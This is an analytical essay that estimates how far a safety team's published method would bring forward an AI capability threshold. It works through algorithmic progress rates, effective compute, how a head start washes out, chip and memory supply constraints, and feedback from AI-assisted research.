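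Estimates for algorithms vary much more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of roughly threefold to fourfold a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives about 3.5-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also gives higher estimates, about sixfold from the most capable models of each period and about ninefold from the models with the most efficient algorithms. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He includes better training data and the further training that turns a raw language model into a reasoning model or assistant, which most older estimates largely omit.

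MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a still higher estimate, between 16× and 60× per year. But this is the rate of decline in the compute needed to reproduce a capability level that some model has already reached. One way to reduce that compute is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Ho points out that distillation doesn't give access to higher capabilities. No model has yet reached the team's threshold, so the catch-up rate would overstate software's share.

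The table shows how the answer changes with the growth rate of algorithms, assuming that compute grows fivefold a year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Software's share (w) | Field shift from 1.5 months of software |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.30 | 0.5 months |
| 3-fold | 0.41 | 0.6 months |
| 6-fold | 0.53 | 0.8 months |
| 10-fold | 0.59 | 0.9 months |
| 50-fold | 0.71 | 1.1 months |

The rates in the table differ by a factor of 25, but the resulting shifts for the field differ by a factor of less than two and a half. The same uncertainty matters far more in other forecasts. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated whether AI research could keep accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers. It did in 49% of the simulations, and knowing the rate of efficiency progress would have removed 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.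 The team can use a much rougher figure because it only needs to know how progress divides between software and compute.

### Improvements that need more compute

The formula treats algorithms and compute as interchangeable, so that doubling either has the same effect. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the same assumption for their main calculation but warn that it is probably wrong. Their extreme counterexample is

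**C = min(A, T) × T**

where C is capability, A is the efficiency of algorithms and T is training compute. As long as T is larger than A, this is the ordinary product A × T and the team's 0.6 months stand. Once algorithms get ahead of compute, capability is simply T². A better algorithm then does nothing until developers have the chips to exploit it, and w is zero.

Ho explains how such effects can distort the measured rate of software progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer is 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 operations, but 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. A field that moved from the smaller run to the larger would therefore record a fourfold gain in efficiency, even if nobody had invented anything new. Part of the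 0.41 attributed to software may therefore come from added compute.

It is hard to say how large a part. That paper's experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and its figures for large models are extrapolated from there to 10^23. Ho also notes that capabilities improved in the year before he wrote (February 2026) without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily. If he is right, a method that improves data or training tasks may carry over to the whole field more fully than one that helps only in larger runs.

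*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Using that as a guide to w leaves at most 0.1 to 0.2 for software, so the team's 1.5 months would move the threshold by only five to nine days. That range for software is probably too low. The paper's frontier begins with Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released GPT-4. Partly for this reason, compute at the paper's frontier grows about 5,000-fold in roughly two years, whereas fivefold annual growth would give 25-fold. Starting from a relatively small model makes scale look more important. The data also end in March 2025, soon after the first reasoning models appeared.

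The formula assumes that whoever reaches the threshold first has the method. This is reasonable if the team publishes, but *Two AI Metrics Diverged (2026)* points out that a company can keep its innovations from spreading, either through secrecy or because they only work with its own models and hardware. In that case, the field shift may be zero unless the company is close to the front.

### When the better model itself counts

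The 1.5 months leave out any direct improvement to the models themselves. Suppose the method also halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality. Doubling efficiency in this way is worth

**12 × ln 2 / (ln 3 + ln 5) = 3.1 months**

of combined growth in algorithms and compute. That is about five times the field shift from faster research, but it lasts only until a rival would have published the same method.

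Suppose a rival would publish the same method in exactly six months. If the method lets AI reach the threshold in month 2, AI would otherwise have reached it just after month 5, so the full 3.1 months count. If AI reaches the threshold in month 5 with the method, it would otherwise have done so when the rival published in month 6, so the gain is one month. If AI reaches the threshold in month 6 or later, the method makes no difference to the date. The direct effect therefore counts only if AI reaches the threshold before rediscovery, and it can never exceed the lead.

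Since the team doesn't know when a rival would publish, it should average over the possible dates. We again assume that rivals would find the method at a combined rate of 2 a year. If the team's publication would put the threshold exactly one year away, there is a 14% chance that nobody else would have published by then, and the direct effect averages about ten days. With the threshold three years away, it averages a few hours. A team that expects the threshold within months needs to include the direct effect, but it should count less than the full 1.5 months for faster research, because that gain builds up over the whole six-month lead.

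### From dollars to weeks

A product can also bring the threshold forward by persuading people to invest. In the 2023 argument over RLHF, Christiano and his critic, Oliver Habryka, tried to estimate the size of this effect for ChatGPT. Their figures were guesses made in a conversation, so they are more useful as a worked example than as an estimate of ChatGPT's actual effect.

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had caused the equivalent of about $10 billion of additional investment in AI capabilities. He put total investment for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside large companies such as Google. On those figures, ChatGPT would have raised investment by 2% to 5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. Christiano guessed that such an increase could bring advanced AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year.

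Christiano didn't show how he got from percentages to weeks, but a rough calculation gives similar numbers. If investment is growing by 50% a year, a 2% increase puts it about two and a half weeks ahead of schedule, and a 5% increase puts it about six weeks ahead. His estimate of one to two weeks would follow if the field reached the threshold earlier by a little over a third of that time. He said the true figure would depend on how fast investment was growing, how quickly returns diminished, how important skilled people were, and how much of the growth was a response to AI progress.

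Habryka thought this estimate gave the money too little weight, because much of the $10 billion would go directly towards general-purpose AI, whereas most AI investment went into applications that did little to advance it. He guessed that the money ChatGPT attracted mattered three to five times as much as other money in AI. Applying his multiplier to Christiano's one to two weeks gives three to ten weeks. Habryka also saw some chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, which the multiplier doesn't capture.

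Overall, Christiano estimated that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The top of his range overlaps with the bottom of the range that Habryka's multiplier gives. Much of the remaining disagreement is therefore about what the money buys, and anyone repeating the exercise for a new product should estimate that before refining the total.

They also discussed whether one product could plausibly have changed investment by $10 billion. Habryka argued that it could, because products and similar events could easily make AI investment vary by $50 billion to $125 billion a year. Christiano added that the individual effects needn't add up to the total variation, because some push investment up and others push it down. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent events could each have moved it by $10 billion. ChatGPT could therefore plausibly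 have had an effect of that size without being a unique turning point.

The estimate also covers a whole product. The effect of RLHF alone is the number of weeks attributed to the product multiplied by RLHF's share of the product's success, which Habryka put much higher than Christiano did.

Without ChatGPT, the money might also have come later. OpenAI released GPT-4 about three and a half months after ChatGPT, and if investors respond to the best AI they can see, GPT-4 would have attracted much of the same money. In that case, ChatGPT brought the $10 billion forward by a few months, and Christiano's single-year case is the closer comparison. But if investors need time to hire people and start companies once they are convinced, the earlier start would have mattered more.

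### A year in how good AI looks

Christiano also guessed about the field as a whole, finding it very plausible that advanced AI would arrive half a year sooner if AI looked as good today as it otherwise would in a year. The other half-year is lost because progress also depends on companies gradually raising their spending, chips improving, people training to enter the field, researchers making other kinds of advances, and developers building products. Impressive AI speeds up each of these processes by less than a year because each also takes time of its own.

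He thought the fraction would be smaller for some kinds of work. He said that if progress was slow only because nobody had thought of RLHF or chain-of-thought prompting, someone would think of them particularly quickly later, since both are fairly obvious and need little preparation. Delaying such an idea by a year would delay the field by much less than half a year. By the same reasoning, if an advance that takes years to prepare arrives early, the field should keep more of the head start.

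Christiano's half applies to a year of visible progress, to which software and compute both contribute. By the earlier formula, software that is 1.5 months ahead makes AI look only 0.6 months better, and half of that is 0.3 months, or about nine days. Halving the team's 1.5 months directly would give 0.75 months, close to the result from effective compute, but would skip the conversion from software progress to visible progress. Whether the team should halve the 0.6 months depends on how much of a head start disappears before the threshold, which the effective-compute formula doesn't address.

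Christiano's guess is most useful for a capability that affects progress in several ways at once, such as a new product that improves research, attracts investors and gives other companies ideas. Adding separate estimates for each effect could easily count the same progress twice. His fraction already includes the response of investment, so adding the weeks from the dollar calculation would count that response again.

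### Why the weights add up to one

All three methods assign weights to the things that drive progress. Suppose each input is ahead of schedule by its own number of months, L₁, L₂ and so on. If these numbers are small, the threshold moves by approximately

**field shift = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + …**

where each w is the pass-through for one input. The inputs must include the calendar, meaning everything that depends only on the date, such as when a class of students graduates. Now suppose that every input, the calendar included, is L months ahead. The world is then exactly where it would otherwise have been L months later, so the threshold must arrive L months early. This is only possible if the weights add up to one.

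In the effective-compute formula, software has a weight of 0.41 and compute has the other 0.59. Investment has no separate weight because it works by buying chips and paying researchers. If more of any input never slows progress, no weight is negative, and since the weights sum to one, none can be greater than one. Putting software alone 1.5 months ahead can then move the threshold by at most 1.5 months, whatever the growth rates are.

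Regulation could be an exception to this rule. If software is ahead of schedule but laws that slow AI down arrive on their usual date, AI might pass the threshold before a law that would have delayed it. Regulation then has a negative weight, so the other weights add up to more than one, and software's weight could exceed one. Someone who claims that an early method will bring the threshold forward by more than its software shift should be able to point to an effect like this, or to a feedback loop through which the method also brings other inputs forward.

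The effective-compute formula attributes all progress to software and compute, and none to processes that run at a fixed calendar pace. If those processes have a weight of one fifth, and software and compute share the rest in the same proportions as before, software's weight falls from 0.41 to 0.32 and the team's field shift falls from 0.6 months to 0.5. If algorithms are also improving sixfold a year instead of threefold, the shift returns to 0.6 months.

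## How a head start washes out when compute and hardware keep their own schedule

The team's field shift of 0.6 months assumes that software is still 1.5 months ahead when AI reaches the threshold. That would be true if the field kept its present pace. But AI companies hire more researchers and run more experiments every year, so they will do the same work faster. A head start therefore *washes out*, meaning it shrinks when measured in months, even if none of the early work goes to waste.

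### Research as a running total

Economists have a standard equation for how research turns into progress. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software. With the terms slightly rearranged, it is

**dA/dt = θ S^λ A^(1−β)**

Here A is the level of algorithms, S is the amount of research input (researchers and the compute for their experiments), and θ sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent λ describes the returns to parallel effort. If λ is 1, doubling the input doubles progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the input gives only 1.5 times the progress, because some people duplicate each other's work and others wait for results.

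The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, constant research effort improves algorithms by a constant percentage each year. If β is positive, the same effort brings a smaller percentage gain every year, so steady growth requires ever more research. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) explains that the long-run growth rate is then proportional to the growth rate of research effort.

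To see what happens to a head start, move everything that involves A to one side of the equation and add up over time:

**A^β/β = θ ∫ S^λ dt + constant**

The right-hand side is a running total of all the research people have done, and each month adds θS^λ to it. The level of algorithms depends only on this total. If software is L months ahead today, the total is larger by L × θS(0)^λ, where S(0) is today's input. From then on both histories add the same amount each month, so the extra amount stays the same. But after T years the field adds θS(T)^λ a month, and the number of months it needs to do the extra work is only

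**L × (S(0)/S(T))^λ**

If inputs grow at a continuous rate n whatever happens in AI, then S(T) is S(0)e^(nT), and the remaining software shift is

**L × e^(−λnT)**

The field has grown, so the same early work is now a small part of a month's work. The exponent β has dropped out because researchers run into the same harder ideas in both histories. This approximation works when the lead is too short for inputs to grow much during it, and 1.5 months is short enough.

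### Three years of growth

Suppose λ is 0.6 and research inputs double every year, so that n is ln 2, or 0.69. After three years the field has eight times the inputs and works about three and a half times as fast, so it can do the team's 1.5 months of extra work in 13 days. Multiplying those 13 days by software's share of progress, 0.41, gives a field shift of about five days.

| Time until the threshold | Fraction of the lead remaining | Software shift | Field shift |
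|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.5 months | 18 days |
| 1 year | 0.66 | 1 month | 12 days |
| 3 years | 0.29 | 13 days | 5 days |
| 10 years | Under 0.02 | 17 hours | 7 hours |

The times in the table start when the software shift is complete. But the shift builds up over the six months after the team publishes, so the last part of it has less time to wash out. If the threshold is three years from publication, accounting for this raises the field shift from five days to six.

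With these inputs, a lead halves about every twenty months. Christiano's guess that half of a year's head start would remain is therefore consistent with a threshold a little under two years away. He gave much the same reason for the loss, so the team should use either his guess or this calculation, since applying both would count the loss twice.

### The general rule

The derivation works for any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A)h(t), in which the pace of progress depends on the present level of algorithms and, separately, on the date. The fraction of a lead that remains after T years is

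**h(0)/h(T)**

In Jones's equation, h is θS^λ. If inputs stay constant, the whole lead survives, no matter how hard new ideas become to find. The lead shrinks if inputs grow on a fixed schedule. If a funding crash halved inputs, a lead of 1.5 months would lengthen to about 2.3 months, because the smaller field would take longer to do the same work.

In the earlier example, a 12% improvement stayed worth two months on a curve that doubles every year. That is right if progress sustains itself, with each level of algorithms producing the next at a constant percentage rate. But algorithms could follow the same curve because research inputs keep growing, in which case, with the inputs assumed here, the two months would shrink to about seventeen days after three years. Both cases produce the same graph of past progress, so estimating how long a lead lasts requires data on research inputs as well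 as on the progress itself.

### How fast inputs grow, and how much that helps

Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, and that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Not all of this compute goes to research, and the number of researchers probably grows more slowly. If the number of researchers grows by 60% a year, and research input is compute to the power 0.4 times labour to the power 0.6, research input grows 1.9-fold a year when research compute grows 2.6-fold. It grows 2.3-fold when research compute grows fourfold, so doubling each year is a reasonable round figure.

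The value of λ is much less certain. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, has a default of 0.4 for software, but one of the paper's calculations uses 0.14. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) surveys ways to measure such parameters and describes the work as full of difficulties. The simplest method divides the growth rate of output by the growth rate of inputs. This gives the ratio λ/β, which matters for whether automated research could keep accelerating, but the rate at which a lead washes out depends on λ and not on β.

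Most of the published evidence is about the ratio. For the chess engine Stockfish, where developers record both the gains from new code and the number of tests they run, Epoch AI estimated a ratio of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Its median estimates were above 1 in four other areas of software, but each relied on a single growth rate for output. The team can't determine from these numbers whether λ is 0.4 or 0.8. The next table shows how much of a lead would remain after three years for several combinations.

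| Yearly growth in research inputs | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 2-fold | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 3-fold | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The team's field shift ranges from eleven days in the top left corner to less than one day in the bottom right, a wider range than uncertainty about software's share of progress produced.

### When the threshold waits for hardware

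So far we have assumed that better algorithms can make up for missing chips. Suppose instead that the threshold requires a training run of a certain size, however good the algorithms are, and that the first data centre large enough opens in March 2029. Researchers would have the necessary algorithms by the end of January without the team's method, and 13 days sooner with it. AI reaches the threshold in March either way, so the field shift is zero.

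If the algorithms wouldn't be ready until June, the data centre would be ready before them and the threshold would move by the full 13 days. With such a strict requirement, the pass-through is zero when hardware comes last and one when software does. A team that sees a 60% chance of hardware coming last would expect an average shift of about five days, the same as before, but the most likely result would be no effect.

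Compute can also limit the research itself. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats researchers' work and the compute for their experiments as separate inputs, with a parameter for how easily one can replace the other. If they are poor substitutes, a method that saves researchers' time but requires as many experiments will hardly speed up research. The team's assumption of 25% faster research would then be too high, and its software shift would be less than 1.5 months even at the start.

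People disagree about how tight this limit is. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls it one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could rapidly improve its own algorithms without more chips, but does not find it convincing. Forethought presents the piece as a rough research note. It also concerns a field in which AI does the research, whereas the team's method would arrive while people still do much of the work.

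### How long it takes to add computing power

The formula requires research inputs to follow the same schedule whether or not the team publishes. For compute this is plausible, because large projects take years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives rough estimates of the time from planning to use:

| What a company needs | Typical lead time |
|---|---|
| Rented chips | Almost none |
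| Tens of thousands of its own chips | 6 months |
| A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

If the team's paper persuaded someone to plan a new chip factory today, the first chips would probably arrive in 2030 or 2031. A company can build a data centre much faster, but only if the chips already exist. xAI built Colossus, which has more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days.

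*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that electric power was the most common constraint on compute in 2024 and 2025, but that chip production had become the tightest by May 2026. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Customers had already booked its capacity for the newest generation through 2028, along with the entire output of an Arizona factory it had not begun to build.

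Memory is also in short supply. Three companies make most of it, and the head of one, SK Hynix, said the shortage could continue until 2030. The special memory in AI chips takes three to four times as much silicon per gigabyte as the ordinary kind, so making more of it leaves less silicon for everything else. Chipmakers have also been reluctant to expand because they have lost a great deal of money building factories for demand that then disappeared.

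Spending more money can't easily fix this kind of shortage. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that production grows only as fast as the slowest step in the supply chain. Doubling the number of finished processors achieves little without memory to go with them.

The same shortages may make the team's lead last longer. Epoch AI expects each tenfold increase in a company's compute to add about a year to lead times, which it estimates would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster of chips from around 2030 to around 2035. If research inputs doubled in the coming year and then stopped growing for two years, two thirds of the lead would remain after three years instead of 29%. The field shift would be twelve days instead of five.

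### Easy ideas, overhangs and markets

β already accounts for ideas getting harder, so the team shouldn't apply a further discount. A field that moves faster uses up its easy ideas sooner and then slows down, which people give as another reason a head start might disappear. But the slower history reaches the same hard ideas L months later and slows down in the same way.

An *overhang* is unused room for fast progress that builds up when one input, such as hardware, gets ahead of another. Suppose chips keep improving while nobody knows how to use them well. Whoever later finds a good method can advance quickly to the level the chips already allow, and so partly catch up with where the field would have been if someone had found the method earlier. If that level rises steadily on its own schedule, and the field closes the gap to it at a rate that would halve a fixed gap in a year, then any lead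 also halves every year, leaving only an eighth after three years.

A head start washes out only if the ceiling keeps rising. If the ceiling stays fixed, progress slows in both histories as they approach it, and the gap in months survives. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats the overhangs in investment, hardware and software as fixed pools that people gradually use up. A commenter objected that the investment overhang doubles every couple of years because global spending on AI chips keeps rising. If the commenter is right, companies that use up this overhang early also leave it less time to grow.

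In the model, early progress also affects how fast AI improves after the threshold. Progress becomes explosive at a fixed level of total capability, so a field that gets there with better software will have used up less of the room for improvement in hardware and investment. Early software progress therefore brings the threshold forward but leaves fewer quick software gains for afterwards, while early investment leaves more. When the author triples the rate at which companies use up the investment overhang, the maximum speed after the threshold rises from 24 to 52 factors of ten a year. The author chose several of the inputs arbitrarily and considers the relative increase more important than the absolute numbers.

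Markets can also cancel a head start. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests that when someone pays for early work on a useful AI application, companies that would have done similar work may see less reason to do it. Progress then returns to its old path unless the funder keeps pushing. This return may take a year or two, and even a boost that fades quickly can be valuable if it comes at a crucial time. Forethought expects the market effect to be weaker for applications with little market reward.

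This argument is stronger for a single application than for AI as a whole. If the team publishes, rivals who were working on the same method can stop. If they move to other problems in AI, their work adds to the software shift. The lead in AI as a whole shrinks only if they leave the field or their employers cut research spending.

Forethought also points out that automation may make early work very easy to repeat later. Suppose that AI agents make all AI research ten times as fast by the time of the threshold, and that the team's method doesn't affect when this happens. By the general rule, the 1.5 months of software progress would then be worth less than five days, and the field shift would be about two days. This calculation doesn't apply if the method also makes the agents arrive earlier.

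### Demand for chips

An obvious objection to the calculation is that better AI increases demand for chips, so hardware doesn't keep its own schedule. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the AI computing capacity that companies added each quarter grew about sixfold a year, according to Epoch AI. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year. At first glance, hardware seems to have responded to impressive software within months.

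That surge happened partly because AI companies outbid phone and computer makers for existing chip-making capacity. Nvidia's new H100 chip, announced before ChatGPT came out, also contributed. New factories can't explain the surge, since CNAS found that TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022.

AI companies now have less spare capacity to take over. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced chip packaging in 2025. Money may also become a limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that capital spending by five large technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Any further increase would then have to come from savings, borrowing or new investors.

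Still, chipmakers do respond to demand. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC's finance chief expects investment to keep rising with customer demand, after investment of $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reports from the same October earnings call that TSMC was adding another factory in Taiwan because of strong demand, with mass production expected to start in the first half of 2028. TSMC also brought forward production at its second Arizona factory to the third quarter of 2027.

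This objection matters more the further away the threshold is. Suppose the team's method makes AI look 0.6 months better, and companies order everything 0.6 months sooner as a result. A data centre could open early enough to affect a threshold three years away, but a new chip factory probably couldn't. With ten years to go, both could, and the extra chips might support further research. The estimate of five days at three years is therefore fairly safe from this objection, but the estimate of seven hours at ten years could be far too low.

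## Testing whether feedback preserves or enlarges a head start

The calculation that left the team with five days assumed that research inputs grow on a fixed schedule. But AI already does some of the research that improves AI, and AI products attract money that pays for chips and researchers. An early advance can therefore speed up later progress, which is why people often say that early advances compound. They may mean that the lead of the history with the early advance grows in capability, or that it grows in months. Only the lead in months determines how much earlier that history reaches the threshold.

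### Twice as capable, still 1.5 months ahead

Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of capability takes half as long as the one before: twelve months, then six, then three. If capability starts at 1, it is 24/(24 − t) after t months. A field with a 1.5-month head start is at 24/(22.5 − t).

| Month | Capability without the head start | Capability with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
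| 12 | 2 | 2.29 | 1.14 |
| 18 | 4 | 5.33 | 1.33 |
| 21 | 8 | 16 | 2 |

The field with the head start is 7% more capable than the other at the beginning and twice as capable by month 21. But in every row, the other field reaches the same capability exactly 1.5 months later. The formula also goes to infinity only 1.5 months sooner for the field with the head start.

The result doesn't depend on this formula. Ord, in a mathematical study of how explosive AI progress could become, considers the general case in which the rate of progress depends only on the present level, so that dA/dt = f(A). The time it takes to climb from level A₀ to level A₁ is then

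**∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to A₁**

Ord uses this integral to find out under what conditions growth would reach infinity in a finite time, but it also shows that a head start stays the same length. The integral doesn't depend on the date, so both histories take the same time to get from one level to a higher one. A lead of 1.5 months at the lower level is therefore still 1.5 months at the higher level.

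Jones's equation from the previous section becomes a case of this kind once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so research input S grows in proportion to A, and progress is proportional to A^(1+λ−β). The gap in months stays the same whatever the value of λ/β. The gap in capability widens if λ/β is above one, because the growth rate rises as algorithms improve, and narrows in percentage terms if λ/β is below one, because the growth rate falls.

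A widening capability gap still matters when one company is ahead of another. Ord warns that a widening gap would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, because a rival a few months behind would have a much weaker system. The safety team plans to give its method to everyone, so its main concern is the date the capability arrives.

### How feedback protects a lead

In reality, research inputs grow partly because AI improves and partly for reasons that have nothing to do with it. Growth that responds to better software arrives earlier in the history with the head start, so it doesn't wash the lead out. If a fraction q of input growth is of this kind, the software shift remaining after T years is

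**L × e^(−λ(1−q)nT)**

With the team's figures and q at one half, 54% of the lead remains after three years, compared with 29% when all growth follows the calendar. The 1.5-month lead shrinks to 24 days instead of 13, and the field shift is ten days instead of five.

Analysts can easily set q too high, because AI also improves when companies add chips. If all input growth responds to AI capability, but software accounts for only 41% of AI's improvement and the chips arrive on their own schedule, then q is 0.41 and 0.48 of the lead remains. An AI research assistant that improves because of a new data centre speeds up research on the same date in both histories, so it shrinks the lead just as hiring on a fixed schedule would.

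Feedback also brings the threshold closer in both histories, which leaves less time for the lead to wash out. If the threshold is two years away instead of three and q is one half, 0.66 of the lead remains and the field shift is twelve days.

These figures assume that better software speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company has to build a new algorithm into a model and put the model to work before its researchers benefit. Suppose that all input growth responds to software after a delay of τ years, and that progress is exponential. The lead then changes at a rate of λn times the difference between the lead τ years ago and the lead now. At first, researchers have the early algorithms but are still using tools from the old schedule, so the lead shrinks. It stops shrinking when the tools catch up, and settles at

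**L/(1 + λnτ)**

A delay of six months leaves 83% of the lead, and a delay of two years leaves 55%. The lead can't grow beyond its original size, because the tools are never further ahead than the algorithms that went into them.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes such a delay in a fuller model. He multiplies the boost that better AI could give to research by the share of it that remains after testing, training and deployment, then divides by the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small gain in capability grows over successive development cycles if the result is above one and fades if it is below one. More researchers or chips can speed up progress without changing whether the gain grows or fades.

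In Burtsev's scenario with weak amplification, AI reaches the level he labels artificial general intelligence after 12.9 years, compared with 24 years without feedback. That eleven-year difference could easily be mistaken for the effect of a head start, but it is the effect of having feedback at all. If two histories had the same feedback and one was 1.5 months ahead, they would reach that level at most 1.5 months apart. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback for illustration, since nobody has measured it directly.

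### What AI contributes to research

The value of q depends on how strongly research, money and recruitment respond to better AI. AI-assisted research probably responds fastest, because a company can use a new model internally as soon as it works. Burtsev assumes a six-month delay, while Ord thinks one cycle of the feedback loop could take months or years.

Cunningham and colleagues collect the available measurements. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. In Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's staff reported about a fourfold productivity gain. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used to run coding models internally grew a hundredfold in six months.

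None of these figures measures how much faster algorithms improve. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, and a hundredfold increase may have started from a very small base. One developer of the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will automate AI research, earlier estimated that AI was speeding up software research by a factor of only 1.1. That estimate is far below the self-reported gains, but it predates the most recent models.

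Cunningham and colleagues used the self-reports to check whether the loop could sustain an acceleration without any growth in staff or compute. They multiply three quantities:

- **The return to research:** they estimate this at 1, because algorithms improved about threefold a year while research effort also grew about threefold.
- **The response of capability to algorithms:** doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index.
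- **The response of research to capability:** this is how much each extra point on the index increases research productivity, and it is the hardest of the three to measure.

The product exceeds one if each point makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold productivity gain over those 16 points is about 9% per point. To reach 15%, researchers would have needed to become roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the loop was not yet sustaining itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

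That conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and effort still grows threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and each point needs to add only 7%, so the estimated 9% would be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and if the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4%.

Their paper came out in September, before METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself. METR's finding suggests that the loop has strengthened, but AI can speed up progress a great deal and still be unable to sustain further acceleration alone. Naam reads OpenAI's data more sceptically, so we shouldn't assume that every laboratory is seeing the same effect. Feedback can protect part of the team's lead even if it is too weak to sustain acceleration.

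### Money and recruitment

Better AI also brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and staff. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, though Anthropic is an outlier. But money raised on investors' expectations covers much more of the companies' spending than current revenue does, so revenue growth doesn't show how much an extra month of software progress would add to research budgets. AI's effect on the wider economy is still small. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that the paper cites, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

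The delay depends on what the money buys. If it pays for a data centre that takes two years to open, the formula above implies that the lead shrinks by almost half even if spending responds fully. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loop out of their main calculation partly because it is slower.

Feedback may become powerful later. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models automated research together with growing output that pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. Most of this feedback would arrive too late to protect the lead before the team's threshold, which comes at the start of that process.

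Recruitment is harder to assess. Impressive AI encourages people to enter the field and companies to hire them, but recruiting an experienced engineer can take months, and a student can take years to join. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Those totals include people who don't do research and people who moved from other AI companies, who add nothing to the field as a whole. The estimates also don't measure how many people would have joined anyway. Because the team has no good measurement of q, it should try values of zero and one half and treat the original eighteen days as the upper limit.

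### Would automated research keep accelerating?

A larger group of studies examines what happens after AI has fully automated AI research. Their central quantity is the return to software research, which is λ/β adjusted for other influences. It is the number of times software doubles when the total thinking put into research doubles. Progress accelerates if the return is above one.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) begins with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjusts it several times:

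| Reason for the adjustment | Return after it |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| Efficiency gains also make models more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after initial training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer find new methods by moving to larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The final value is close to the starting one only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. Several of those adjustments are judgment calls, so Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after automation.

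Forethought's simulation also needs the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to the limits of software. For the speed-up, Forethought imagines replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. That provides 900 times as much labour, but a simple calculation makes software progress only 15 times as fast, because experiments still need compute and researchers duplicate work. Forethought uses a more cautious median of 8, within a range of 2 to 32. It assumes that efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten, but admits that this range involves a fair amount of guesswork.

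With these inputs, there is about a 60% chance that AI makes more than three years of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance that it makes more than ten. The simulation holds compute constant. Growth in compute would add to the progress, but if that growth followed a fixed schedule, it would also reduce a lead.

The results matter to a team whose threshold lies beyond full automation, such as AI far more capable than any human expert. If the team's method brings full automation forward by ten days and progress then depends only on software, the later threshold also comes ten days early. But if software is improving eight times as fast, those ten days bring as much progress as eighty days at the old pace. A ten-day lead could therefore give one company a large advantage over another while barely changing when the world reaches the later threshold.

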